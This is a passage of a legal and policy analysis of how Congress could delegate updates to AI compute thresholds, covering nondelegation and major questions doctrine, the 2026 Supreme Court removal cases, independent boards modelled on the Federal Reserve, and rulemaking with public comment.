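Suppose Congress rewrote clause C to use an index published by a private research institute. If each new figure changed the threshold automatically, the institute would be deciding who has legal duties, and developers would have a serious constitutional argument. That argument would be weaker than the one against the coal producers, who were regulating their own competitors, but it would get stronger if AI companies funded or staffed the institute. If the Secretary instead had to review each figure, could correct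 it, and issued it officially, the arrangement would be much more like the FCC's and could be lawful even if the Secretary never changed a figure.

The comparison with the telephone company is imperfect. An institute that valued its independence would not let the Secretary appoint its board or approve its budget, so the Secretary's control would depend more on the power to reject the institute's figure. The telephone company's job is also more mechanical, since on the revenue side it only does addition, and it must ask the FCC whenever the rules are unclear. Choosing an index's reference model and training scale takes more judgment, so Congress or the Secretary should settle both before the institute starts measuring.

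Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting in *Consumers' Research*, listed several objections that nobody had properly argued, including that the statute might not allow the FCC to pass any work to the company and that a board dominated by people with a financial stake in the program might violate due process. Congress could address the statutory objection by expressly authorizing the Secretary to use an outside index. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the majority but doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule against private delegation.

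The majority also rejected the Fifth Circuit's combination theory, reasoning that if Congress may give the Secretary the choice and the Secretary may take advice from the institute, the two together are also lawful.

### Justice Gorsuch's stricter test

Gorsuch has argued for a stricter test since his dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), which called for a return to older limits on delegation. The Court upheld the law in that case, which let the Attorney General decide how registration requirements applied to sex offenders convicted before it passed. Under Gorsuch's test, Congress must make the policy decisions that govern private conduct. It may then let the executive fill in details, or it may make a law's effect depend on facts the executive finds. Congress may also give the President wide discretion in areas where the President already has constitutional power, such as foreign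 affairs.

He did not apply these limits in *Consumers' Research*, because the challengers hadn't asked him to. Instead, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, he argued that the telephone charge failed even the modern test. In his view, the amount of guidance Congress must give depends on the power it delegates, and taxation is among the greatest powers. He could find no case in which the Court had let an agency levy a domestic tax unless Congress had set the rate, though he allowed that a cap might be enough. He thought even an absurdly high cap would have some value, because members of Congress would have to defend it to voters.

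Clause C fits the *Gundy* limits well, since Congress decides to hold performance constant and the Secretary only finds a fact. Gorsuch explained *J.W. Hampton* similarly, but he also stressed that the tariff could move only within numerical bounds. Congress could bring clause C closer to that case by adding a floor, such as 10^24 operations. Section 4 is again the weak point. If it let the Secretary pick the reference model, the Secretary would be doing more than finding a fact.

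Clause B would be harder to defend. Measuring gains in efficiency is fact-finding, and choosing among reasonable tests of capability could count as filling in details. But the Secretary must also consider the burden on developers, and the clause doesn't specify how to weigh that burden against capability. Gorsuch complained that the FCC had to balance factors with no common measure, and he would probably object here too. His demand for a numerical rate concerned taxes, so it would not apply directly to a compute threshold, but he also said that Congress must give far more detailed instructions when it wants an agency to regulate an entire industry. Congress could improve clause B's chances by limiting the adjustment for burden, for example by letting the Secretary set the threshold at no more than twice the number that corresponds to equal capability.

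### Whether the nondelegation revival has stalled

Gorsuch's test is not the law and has become less likely to be adopted. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), begins, "It's been another bad year for nondelegation." Four justices had signaled interest in a stricter doctrine in *Gundy*, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who took no part in that case, later seemed receptive. But only three justices dissented in the 2025 case. Kavanaugh and Chief Justice Roberts, who had joined the *Gundy* dissent, both sided with Kagan.

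In a separate opinion, Kavanaugh suggested that the intelligible principle test may have lasted because judges struggle to agree on a workable replacement. He also thought the major questions doctrine and the end of Chevron deference had substantially reduced the dangers of broad delegation. He was more worried about independent agencies, whose leaders the President can't dismiss at will. He floated a stricter test for them, under which they might have to get Congress's approval before their rules took effect.

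Gorsuch found some encouragement in the majority's silence about the provisions on "advanced" and "additional" services. He called it the first time in a long time that the Court had faced a delegation and "found no way to save it". That is a strong interpretation of a footnote, though the footnote leaves room for another lawsuit.

The dissenters also disagree about how far the doctrine reaches. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a tariff case, Thomas argued that the doctrine covers only rules that can deprive people of life, liberty or property, so Congress may freely delegate its power over import duties. Gorsuch rejected that distinction. Under either view, the doctrine would cover a compute threshold backed by fines on American developers, so both justices might vote against clause B. They would need three more votes, or two if Alito joined them, and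 it's hard to see which other justices would agree. For now, a court is much more likely to narrowly interpret a power to update thresholds than to strike it down.

### Coal plants and tariffs

Courts apply the major questions doctrine by reading statutes narrowly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency relied on a statute that let it base emission limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The Court held that this phrase did not empower the agency to force a nationwide shift away from coal, though it accepted that the words could be defined that broadly. The agency was claiming a highly consequential power on an uncertain basis, and the Court thought Congress would have granted such a power clearly if it had meant to.

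In *Learning Resources*, the Supreme Court considered whether the same idea applies to the President. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property during an emergency. President Trump used it to impose tariffs on imports from all trading partners. The tariffs on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent at one point. The government collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). On February 20, 2026, the Court held six to three that the act does not authorize tariffs.

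Only three of the six justices in the majority, Roberts, Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. Kagan, Jackson and Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought that ordinary interpretation gave the same answer and that the Court did not need a special rule. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) describes the six as sharply divided on the point, and The Regulatory Review concludes that the doctrine now "appears more tenuous".

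That conclusion may be too strong for domestic regulation. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented, but they supported the doctrine in earlier cases, and Kavanaugh's dissent argued for a foreign affairs exception. If a developer challenged an AI safety rule that applied to American companies, six justices might still be willing to use the doctrine.

The justices would not all use the major questions doctrine in the same way. Barrett thinks Gorsuch would make Congress speak precisely whenever it gives away a major power. She treats the doctrine as a way of reading words in context, and accepts that "less obvious" clues can show Congress meant to delegate.

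Roberts's opinion also contains a rough template for drafters. He wrote that when Congress has delegated power over tariffs, it has mentioned duties explicitly and set strict limits. One statute caps tariffs at 15 percent and 150 days, and others require an investigation or public hearings. Congress could do the same for compute thresholds by explicitly granting the power to lower them, limiting the size of each change and requiring the agency to publish its evidence first.

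### When a lower number becomes a major question

Lowering a threshold from 10^26 operations to 3.3 × 10^25 would not be a major question. It would add a few companies, most of them large, to those that must publish safety documents. The stakes in earlier cases were far higher. *Learning Resources* lists $430 billion for student debt relief, nearly $50 billion for a ban on evictions, and billions of dollars in compliance costs for the power plant rule. If an AI safety law cost each developer $1 million, a threshold would have to cover thousands of developers to reach the bottom of that range.

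If efficiency keeps improving quickly, the threshold could fall far enough to cover universities, banks and hospital groups. At a sixfold annual gain, the update formula lowers a threshold of 10^26 operations to 4.6 × 10^23 in three years. California's SB 1047 paired 10^26 operations with a cost of $100 million. If that is roughly what such a training run costs, a run of 4.6 × 10^23 operations costs less than half a million dollars, which those institutions could afford even before chips get cheaper. The type of duty also matters, since requiring developers to publish a document is much less drastic than requiring them to get a license before training.

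In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court rejected a reading of the Clean Air Act that would have required permits for many small sources of greenhouse gases. EPA had tried to avoid covering those sources by replacing the statute's numerical thresholds with much higher ones, but the Court said the agency had no power to rewrite them.

Under clause A, which leaves "frontier model" undefined, a Secretary who tried to regulate hospitals would almost certainly lose. Under clause B, the Secretary would have a good argument that Congress must have expected the number to fall as methods improved, because it ordered regular revisions to keep capability constant. The hospital would answer that a law about frontier models was never meant for hospitals. Gorsuch might find that persuasive, while Barrett would probably give more weight to the instruction to revise. Congress could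 remove most of the doubt by adding that the Secretary must follow the capability standard even if the new number covers small developers. Under clause C, the doctrine hardly applies, because the Secretary makes no policy choice.

An agency's track record could also affect the outcome. Roberts found it telling that in almost half a century no President had used the 1977 act to impose tariffs. An agency that updates its threshold every year would build a record of modest changes that Congress had seen and left alone. If it did not change the threshold for eight years and then cut it by a factor of a thousand, a court could easily conclude that the agency had discovered a new power in an old statute.

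### National security

The government might try to avoid these problems by calling a compute threshold a national security measure. Kavanaugh's opinion in *Consumers' Research* offers some support. He wrote that the nondelegation doctrine plays an even more limited role in national security and foreign policy, and that the Court had never applied the major questions doctrine there. He reasoned that Congress usually wants the President to have flexibility in these areas and that the President has some constitutional power to act without Congress.

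The Harvard Law Review comment, written before the tariff decision, said that Kavanaugh, Gorsuch and like-minded justices could uphold broad delegations on this basis. It suggested that challengers might find five votes more easily by arguing about the statute's meaning, which is how the tariff challengers won.

In *Learning Resources*, Roberts refused to make an exception for tariffs, because the Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone. He accepted that Congress may intend to give the President wide discretion in many other foreign affairs or national security contexts. *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, argues that the decision disrupts the old assumption that courts treat foreign affairs as the President's natural domain. Roberts's reasoning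 was narrower, and only two other justices joined that part of his opinion.

Treasury's thresholds for investment in Chinese AI companies have the best claim to an exception. They concern money going to a foreign rival, and even Thomas, who takes a strict view of delegation at home, thinks Congress may delegate power over foreign commerce. A duty on American developers to publish safety frameworks has a weaker claim. The government could point out that advanced models might help someone build a weapon, but the President has no obvious power, without Congress, to make a private company in California publish anything. Kavanaugh also described the major questions doctrine as a presumption about "the domestic sphere", where most of the developers covered by a lower threshold would be.

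## The case for an independent body modelled on the Federal Reserve

If Congress may lawfully delegate updates to a compute threshold, it must still choose who makes them. One candidate is a board like that of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, whose members the President can't dismiss over a policy disagreement. The economic argument for such a board is strong, but since June 2026 Congress has almost certainly lacked the power to create one that sets a binding threshold. It can probably still create an independent body that publishes the efficiency index.

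### Promises that governments want to break

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why a government can do better by giving up a choice. A policy is time-inconsistent if the government wants to promise it today but will want to break the promise later. People foresee this, so they ignore the promise.

Inflation is the standard example. Workers and companies agree on wages based on the inflation they expect. Once they have done so, the government can raise employment for a while by letting prices rise faster than expected. In a simplified version that Robert Barro and David Gordon published in 1983, the government tries to minimize

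loss = (a ÷ 2) × inflation² − b × (inflation − expected inflation)

where a measures how much it dislikes inflation and b how much it gains from a surprise. Whatever people expect, the government's best choice is inflation of b ÷ a. If a is 1 and b is 4, that means 4 percent. People work this out and expect 4 percent, so nobody is surprised, employment doesn't rise, and the loss is 8. If the government could bind itself to zero inflation, the loss would be zero.

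In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff suggested remedying this by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the banker's weight on inflation, a, is 4, inflation falls to 1 percent and the loss by the public's own measure falls to 0.5. But such a banker does too little for employment after an unexpected event such as a jump in oil prices. Rogoff concluded that the banker should be stricter than the public, but not infinitely strict.

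American politicians had reached a similar conclusion much earlier. During the Revolutionary War, the Continental Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. According to Chief Justice Roberts in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Congress realized it would have to "tie its own hands" by putting the power to create money elsewhere.

### Why a threshold might need the same protection

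Kydland and Prescott also gave an example closer to compute thresholds. A government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defenses there. People build anyway, because they know the government will protect the houses once they exist.

Updates to a threshold could fail in the same way. Suppose, using invented figures, that an update would bring a developer under the law, and that covering this developer is worth $5 million to the public. Compliance costs $1 million if the developer prepares a year ahead. Otherwise it has to delay a release, which costs $10 million. The government would like to promise the update, because the country gains $4 million if the developer prepares. But if the developer hasn't prepared, going ahead does $5 million more harm than good, so a reasonable government grants another year. The developer foresees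 this and doesn't prepare, and the same thing happens the next year. A board that cared about little except keeping the threshold current would go ahead regardless. Knowing that, the developer would prepare and avoid the delay.

Lobbying makes the problem worse. The companies that a lower threshold would newly cover know who they are and can lobby against it, while its benefits are spread across the whole country. The largest companies may want a lower threshold because it would burden smaller rivals. Mark Thomas (2026) warns in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that incumbents would have an interest in drawing the boundary to suit themselves.

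A president could also raise the threshold to help a friendly company, or lower it to cover one that had fallen out of favor. Mark Thomas describes how the Commerce Department imposed export controls when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, forcing the company to disable it, and how the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Whatever the merits of those decisions, a developer who watched them would be unlikely to assume that officials will stick to a published schedule.

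The Federal Reserve has several defenses against this sort of pressure. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the President can remove them only "for cause", and Congress does not control its budget. A threshold board with the same protections could make an unpopular update without its members losing their jobs or its staff losing funding.

The comparison with monetary policy is imperfect. Kydland and Prescott preferred a fixed rule to discretion, and a fixed rule for thresholds would look more like a statutory formula than a board. A board is attractive because no formula can anticipate every surprise, and estimates of efficiency gains already differ widely. But that uncertainty also makes a board harder to hold to account. Anyone can look up whether inflation is near the central bank's 2 percent target. If a board divided its threshold by six when other researchers had measured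 a twofold efficiency gain, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was right, mistaken or biased.

### Who has proposed one

The closest published proposal to a Federal Reserve for AI is Fred Lumiere's *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* (2026), a draft self-published in April. It calls for a Federal AI Safety Commission with seven members, staggered 14-year terms, removal protection and funding from fees on developers. The members would elect their own chair, which goes further than the Federal Reserve, where the President picks the chair. The draft would also let "the administering body" adjust compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations as training becomes more efficient, without specifying whether that body would be the commission.

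With seven seats and 14-year terms, a seat opens every two years, so a president who serves eight years fills four of the seven, even if nobody resigns early. Lumiere is therefore wrong to argue that 14-year terms would prevent any single president from appointing a majority. Nine seats with 18-year terms would limit the same president to four of the nine.

ControlAI, an advocacy group, proposes turning the government's AI safety institute into an independent agency outside the Commerce Department, with power to regulate models above certain compute thresholds and intelligence benchmarks. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), Cass Sunstein, a law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, calls for a new commission, probably with five members. He sees a good argument in principle for making it independent of the President, but thinks it unlikely, though not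 impossible, that Congress has the constitutional power to do so.

### Trump v. Slaughter

The obstacle is *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided six to three on June 29, 2026. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and by statute the President could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired the two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not allege any of the statutory grounds. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, and the Supreme Court took the case before the appeals court had ruled.

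Slaughter relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which involved the same agency and the same statutory wording. President Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a commissioner appointed by President Hoover, without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for back pay. The Court ruled unanimously for the estate, reasoning that the FTC exercised no part of the executive power because it acted in a "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" way to help Congress and the courts. Congress used that decision for ninety years as the legal basis for independent agencies.

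Roberts, writing for the majority in *Slaughter*, started from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one President. He reasoned that because the President can't carry out the laws alone, the officials who help must answer to the President, who must therefore be able to dismiss them. He found support in the First Congress's debates of 1789 and in *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which the Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent to fire a postmaster. He also traced how later cases had narrowed *Humphrey's Executor* by classifying more of what agencies do as executive. He said that if anything was left of the case beyond its application to bodies with no executive power, "we overrule it".

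The majority listed three powers that make the FTC executive: issuing rules with the force of law, deciding cases against companies in-house, and suing in federal court. A threshold board might never sue anyone, but it would issue a binding rule about who has legal duties. Roberts called the power to flesh out a statute in this way "executive through and through". He wrote that an agency exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it", when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties.

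The argument that would defend an independent threshold board against a nondelegation challenge also strengthens the case that the President must be able to fire its members. The board's lawyers would argue that Congress made the policy and the board only fills in details, so it isn't making law. Under *Humphrey's Executor*, filling in details could count as helping Congress, but the modern Court calls it executing the law, which is the President's responsibility.

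Justice Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), she argued that the founders disagreed about removal far more than the majority admitted, and that the ruling upset a practice going back to the Interstate Commerce Commission of 1887. She predicted "chaos" in the lower courts and agencies.

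The majority also attacked the idea that independence takes politics out of decisions. Roberts wrote that an agency the President can't control often just becomes more obedient to Congress, and he quoted a 2001 article that Kagan wrote as a professor in support. This is a fair objection to the economic argument. A threshold board protected from the White House would still face pressure from the committee chairs who could rewrite its statute, and AI companies can lobby them too.

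The Court left several questions open. It said Congress may still set up independent bodies to help with its own work, and that not every office Congress creates has executive power. It did not decide the status of judges on specialized courts such as the Tax Court. It also said its decision should not be read to cast doubt on the Federal Reserve, which it discussed at length in another case the same day.

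### Trump v. Cook and the exception for the Federal Reserve

In August 2025 a housing official accused Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs to 2038, of mortgage fraud. Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!" and a few days later announced that he had removed her for cause. No president had tried to fire a governor before. A district court ordered that Cook stay in office while she challenged the removal. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order, but the Court refused by a vote of five to four.

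Roberts wrote this opinion as well, joined by Kavanaugh and the three *Slaughter* dissenters. The majority ruled on the narrow ground that Trump had not given Cook proper notice of the charges and a chance to respond. It also held that "cause" sets a substantial threshold, which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. With a lower threshold, any past mistake could serve as a pretext for removal, and governors would know this when they voted.

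The government hadn't disputed that Congress may protect the governors, but Justice Thomas did in dissent, and the majority relied on history to answer him. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second Bank in 1816, and kept both largely free of presidential control. The President appointed only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors, and private shareholders chose the rest. Roberts concluded that the Federal Reserve follows this tradition of keeping monetary policy away from political interference.

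Justice Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, wrote that the two rulings, issued on the same day, were in "serious tension". "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" she asked. She pointed out that the early banks differed from the Federal Reserve in important ways, and that the Court hadn't explained whether all of the Federal Reserve's regulatory powers are connected to monetary policy. She also asked whether history might support other exceptions.

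Barrett's objection seems logically right. The Federal Reserve writes rules that bind private banks and punishes those that break them, which is executive power by the definition in *Slaughter*. Kavanaugh's concurrence gives a more practical reason for the exception. He did not want to "risk destabilizing the U.S. economy" by leaving the question open. That concern doesn't justify an exception for a new AI board, since markets don't depend on an institution that doesn't exist yet.

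Even Federal Reserve governors may be less protected from removal than they seem. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) notes that presidents can still fire governors if they establish cause more carefully than Trump did. Trump signaled that he would keep trying to remove Cook, according to Semafor's *Supreme Court says Trump can’t fire Fed governor — for now*.

### Could a threshold board claim the exception?

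The majority in *Cook* used politicians' short-term temptations to explain a tradition, and AI thresholds don't have one. A board's lawyers could still argue that the principle extends beyond banking, because temptations that justify protecting interest rates might also justify protecting a safety threshold. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that courts may look for founding-era counterparts when other officials claim protection from removal, and it describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far.

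The best founding-era counterpart for a measuring body is probably the Mint Board of 1792, and it counts against making such a body independent. The Mint Board oversaw the yearly testing of the nation's coins, and Slaughter's side cited it as an early agency with some independence. The majority replied that most of its members were cabinet secretaries, whom the President could fire at any time, and that the President could also have dropped the Chief Justice from the board.

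Congress might try to use the exception by giving the job to the Federal Reserve. The majority anticipated this in a footnote, writing that upholding the Federal Reserve's existing powers doesn't mean Congress could add regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Deciding which AI models need a safety framework is very far removed from monetary policy.

A threshold board also seems unlikely to win enough votes on the Court. Three members of the *Cook* majority would protect independent agencies generally, so the board would need both Roberts and Kavanaugh. But Roberts wrote *Slaughter*, and Kavanaugh had already said in *Consumers' Research* that independent agencies worried him more than broad delegation did. Barrett might in theory accept another historical exception, but someone would first have to find historical support for it.

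If Congress created a board anyway and protected its members from removal, a court would probably strike down only the protection and leave the board and its powers in place. The President would then control a board that Congress had designed to be independent. Justice Gorsuch noted in his *Slaughter* concurrence that taking such power back could require a veto-proof majority, because a president would have little reason to sign a bill giving it up. Congress could include a clause ending the board's power to change the threshold if its members lose their protection.

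As a substitute, Sunstein suggests that the President publicly agree not to remove commissioners without cause. He acknowledges that nobody could enforce the agreement but thinks it could still matter. It might for a while, since breaking it would be embarrassing. But the next president won't have made the agreement, and it is the kind of promise Kydland and Prescott warned about.

### Whether calculating a number is executive power

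Supporters of a board might answer that it doesn't need power over anyone. Under clause C, the statutory formula, the board would only calculate the efficiency index, and the formula would determine the threshold. The Court considered a similar arrangement in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986).

In 1985 Congress passed a law to shrink the budget deficit. It set a maximum deficit for each year and required automatic spending cuts if the expected deficit was higher. Two budget offices, one for Congress and one for the President, estimated the deficit and the cuts needed in each program. The Comptroller General, head of what was then called the General Accounting Office, reviewed their figures and reported his own to the President. The President then had to order exactly the cuts in that report.

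By law, only Congress could remove the Comptroller General. The Court held, seven to two, that Congress couldn't give such an official a part in executing the law. The majority rejected the defenders' argument that the job was mechanical, because the Comptroller General had to exercise judgment about the facts and interpret the act to decide which calculations it required. The majority called interpreting a law to carry it out "the very essence" of executing it. Roberts quoted those words in *Slaughter* to explain why the FTC is executive.

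*Bowsher* is an inexact precedent for a threshold board because the constitutional fault there was that Congress had kept the power to remove the Comptroller General, whereas nobody could remove the board's members without cause. But both cases raise the same question of what counts as executing a law, and on that question the board is in a worse position than the Comptroller General. Deficit forecasts require judgment, but forecasters at least agree on what a deficit is, while researchers still disagree about how to measure efficiency. If the board's figure automatically changed who has legal duties, a court would almost certainly treat the board as executive.

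Congress could make the calculation more mechanical by specifying the data, the reference model and the arithmetic. At some point the job might become too trivial to count as executing the law. But then a board would have little judgment to protect, so Congress would have less reason to create it.

### An independent index and a removable official

The most promising option is to have an independent body publish the index and let the Secretary of Commerce, whom the President can fire, decide whether to adopt the threshold it implies. In *Slaughter* the Supreme Court contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can count as helping Congress. A body that studied algorithmic efficiency and reported to Congress would fit that description well, especially if Congress placed it in the legislative branch.

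The body could ask developers for their training records and buy computing time to run its own experiments. But if it could fine developers for refusing, it would be using government power against private parties, which would again put its members' protection from removal in doubt. Congress could instead have the Secretary collect the records and pass them on, though a hostile Secretary might pass on very little.

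Banking regulation offers a model for linking an index to regulators' decisions. International rules let national regulators make banks hold extra capital when lending grows unusually fast. Regulators use a public measure of credit as a reference point, which they must address openly but don't have to follow. Pranav Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes this arrangement, called "guided discretion", for AI. A Capability Surge Index would track how quickly the leading labs' systems were growing in effective compute, autonomy and reach. A government coordinator would have to respond to the index publicly but would keep the final say over safety requirements.

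Congress could write a similar duty for compute thresholds:

> "The Institute shall publish the efficiency index each January. Within 90 days, the Secretary shall either set the threshold at the number the index implies or set a different number and publish the reasons."

The word "or" matters because it lets the Secretary depart from the Institute's number, so the Institute only gives advice. If the Secretary had to adopt the number, the Institute would be in the Comptroller General's position. The advice would still carry weight, because a Secretary who rejected it would have to give reasons that could survive arbitrary-and-capricious review.

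This recovers some, but by no means all, of the commitment that a Federal Reserve for AI would provide. In the example of the unprepared developer, the Secretary can still grant another year for a good reason, and "the industry isn't ready" may be one. But the Secretary can't easily pretend that efficiency hasn't improved.

### Protected staff, separate funding and voting rules

Congress could also try to protect a lower-ranking official, such as a chief statistician whom the Secretary appoints and can dismiss only for cause. Before *Slaughter*, the Court accepted such protection for some "inferior officers" who worked under a superior official and had limited duties and no policymaking power. The Congressional Research Service says that *Slaughter* raises doubts about whether Congress can still limit such officers' removal, and about job protections for ordinary civil servants. A statistician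 who only measured efficiency would have a better claim to protection than one who set the threshold. But the Secretary could still decline to use the protected statistician's figures.

Separate funding is legally more secure. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve rather than from yearly appropriations. Its director requests what the bureau reasonably needs, up to a cap. In *CFPB v. CFSA* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement seven to two, holding that an appropriation is just a law that authorizes spending from a specified source for specified purposes. Congress could fund an AI index the same way, or from fees on developers.

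But separate funding and removal protection work best together. If the President can fire the head, separate funding frees the agency from Congress but not from the White House. In February 2025 the consumer bureau's acting director, whom Trump had chosen, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. That summer Congress cut the bureau's funding cap by almost half. Separate funding would do more good for an index body in the legislative branch, because it would depend most on Congress.

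White House review also limits agencies that used to be independent. An executive order of February 2025 required them to submit significant draft rules for the same review as other agencies. It exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks. A commission that wanted to lower a compute threshold would therefore need the President's staff to clear its draft, even if the President never threatened to fire anyone. The order would not cover an index body in the legislative branch.

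The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still set procedures for multimember agencies, such as a quorum or a supermajority vote. If a five-member commission can have at most three members from one party and needs four votes to change a threshold, the President's party can't act alone. If the President fires the two members from the other party, the commission can't act at all. This protects against politically motivated updates, but not against neglect. A compute threshold goes out of date when nobody acts, so a president who wanted to spare developers could just leave the seats empty.

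### A private board under a government supervisor

Because government agencies are under presidential control, several people have looked outside the government for an independent regulator. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that regulates stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) reports that Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, called for such a body on July 14, 2026. Within a week, Claims Journal (2026) reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

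Mark Thomas gives the fullest account of how this could preserve independence after *Slaughter*. The President can fire the supervisor but not the members of a private nonprofit's board. Thomas would give board members staggered terms of more than four years and let only the board remove them. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, as at FINRA, which has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. The supervisor would have to approve every rule, because a private body can't make binding rules on its own.

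The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, doubts that a neat division between a private body and its supervisor will last. It cites the history of American stock exchanges, which had substantial authority to govern themselves under a 1934 law.

Compute thresholds raise a more direct problem, because they determine which companies must join the private body, pay for compliance and vote on its rules. Existing members therefore have an obvious interest in where the threshold is set. For that reason, Mark Thomas would leave updates to the government supervisor and let the private body only give advice. Even the most detailed plan for independence after *Slaughter* thus lets an official whom the President can fire set the threshold.

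## The case for rulemaking by an executive agency with public comment

The President can already dismiss the Secretary of Commerce, so *Trump v. Slaughter* poses no problem for a threshold that the Secretary sets. Congress could expressly authorize the Secretary to set the threshold and require notice-and-comment rulemaking for every update. Agencies set many technical numbers this way, and it's probably the safest design for an update that calls for judgment. But rulemaking is slow, and the FRONTIER Act, the July 2026 House bill that relies on it, would let the agency move the threshold in only one direction.

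### Expertise, evidence and legal footing

Even with an efficiency index, someone has to decide whether the index suits the models in question, whether a new training method has made it misleading, and how much burden is reasonable for a small company. A department can hire specialists and keep them on the problem from year to year, which a congressional office with many other subjects to cover can't easily do.

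An agency can also replace a measure that no longer works, if Congress lets it define "frontier model" and not just change the number of operations in the definition. The export controls of the 1990s defined a supercomputer by millions of theoretical operations per second. That unit eventually became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best", according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*.

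Public comment brings in evidence that the government lacks. Developers know how much computation their models took and what compliance costs. A company that thinks the index exaggerates progress has good reason to produce data to show it, which rivals and outside researchers can then challenge. Companies with money at stake will comment more than anyone else, so the record will favor them, but their arguments will at least be public.

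Rulemaking by an executive agency also has a good legal basis, because agencies nearly always won in Goodwin and Holm's count once judges found that Congress had delegated authority to them. Presidential control also makes it easier to comply with the Constitution's rule on appointments. The FRONTIER Act would have the Secretary of Commerce appoint a new Under Secretary for AI Security to write the regulations, and the Constitution allows a department head to appoint only "inferior" officers. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of a health task force were inferior officers because the Health Secretary could remove them at will and review their recommendations. An Under Secretary whom the Secretary can fire and overrule would probably qualify. Members of an independent board would probably need presidential nomination and Senate confirmation.

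### The steps of a threshold rule

Suppose Congress has enacted clause B, which lets the Secretary replace 10^26 operations with another number, and the efficiency index has just reached 3. An update might go like this:

| Step | What happens | Illustrative time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting | Staff choose the data, compare possible thresholds and estimate costs | 3 months |
| First White House review | The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) examines the draft | 3 months |
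| Proposal and comment | The agency publishes the proposal and its evidence, and anyone can respond | 2 months |
| Revision | Staff answer the comments and settle on a number | 4 months |
| Second White House review | OIRA examines the final rule | 3 months |
| Waiting period | Developers prepare before the rule takes effect | 2 months |

That adds up to 17 months, or 11 without White House review, and efficiency keeps improving in the meantime.

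Since *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington has required agencies to disclose the technical data and methods behind a proposed rule in time for the public to criticize them. In 2008 it ruled against the FCC for blacking out parts of staff studies on radio interference before releasing them. The Secretary should therefore publish the index's data, its reference model, its scale of training and the calculation that leads to the threshold with the proposal. This is easy if the index relies on public benchmarks. If it relies on developers' confidential training records, the Secretary might publish anonymized figures, but a threshold that depends entirely on data nobody else can check would be vulnerable to legal challenge.

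The disclosure requirement may not last. The APA requires only that a notice either give the terms or substance of the proposal or describe the issues involved. Justice Kavanaugh, then a D.C. Circuit judge, argued in the 2008 case that the requirement had no basis in that text, and the Supreme Court might well agree with him. Congress can avoid the problem by requiring the agency, in the AI statute, to publish its data and method.

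The Secretary must answer significant comments, but not every comment. A developer might object that the index measures gains in huge training runs and that smaller runs have gained much less. This objection is serious because there is evidence that the benefit of some algorithms depends on scale. The Secretary could use a separate estimate for smaller runs or explain why one estimate is good enough. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), commenters had asked whether a 23-state air pollution plan would still make sense if some of the states dropped out. The Supreme Court voted five to four to block the plan during the litigation because EPA had probably not given an adequate answer.

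The final threshold can differ from the proposed one if it is a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning roughly that commenters could have anticipated it. A Secretary who proposes 3.3 × 10^25 operations and then adopts 1.1 × 10^25 without warning might have to take comments again. It would be better to propose the method as well as the number, and to announce that the final rule will use the latest index.

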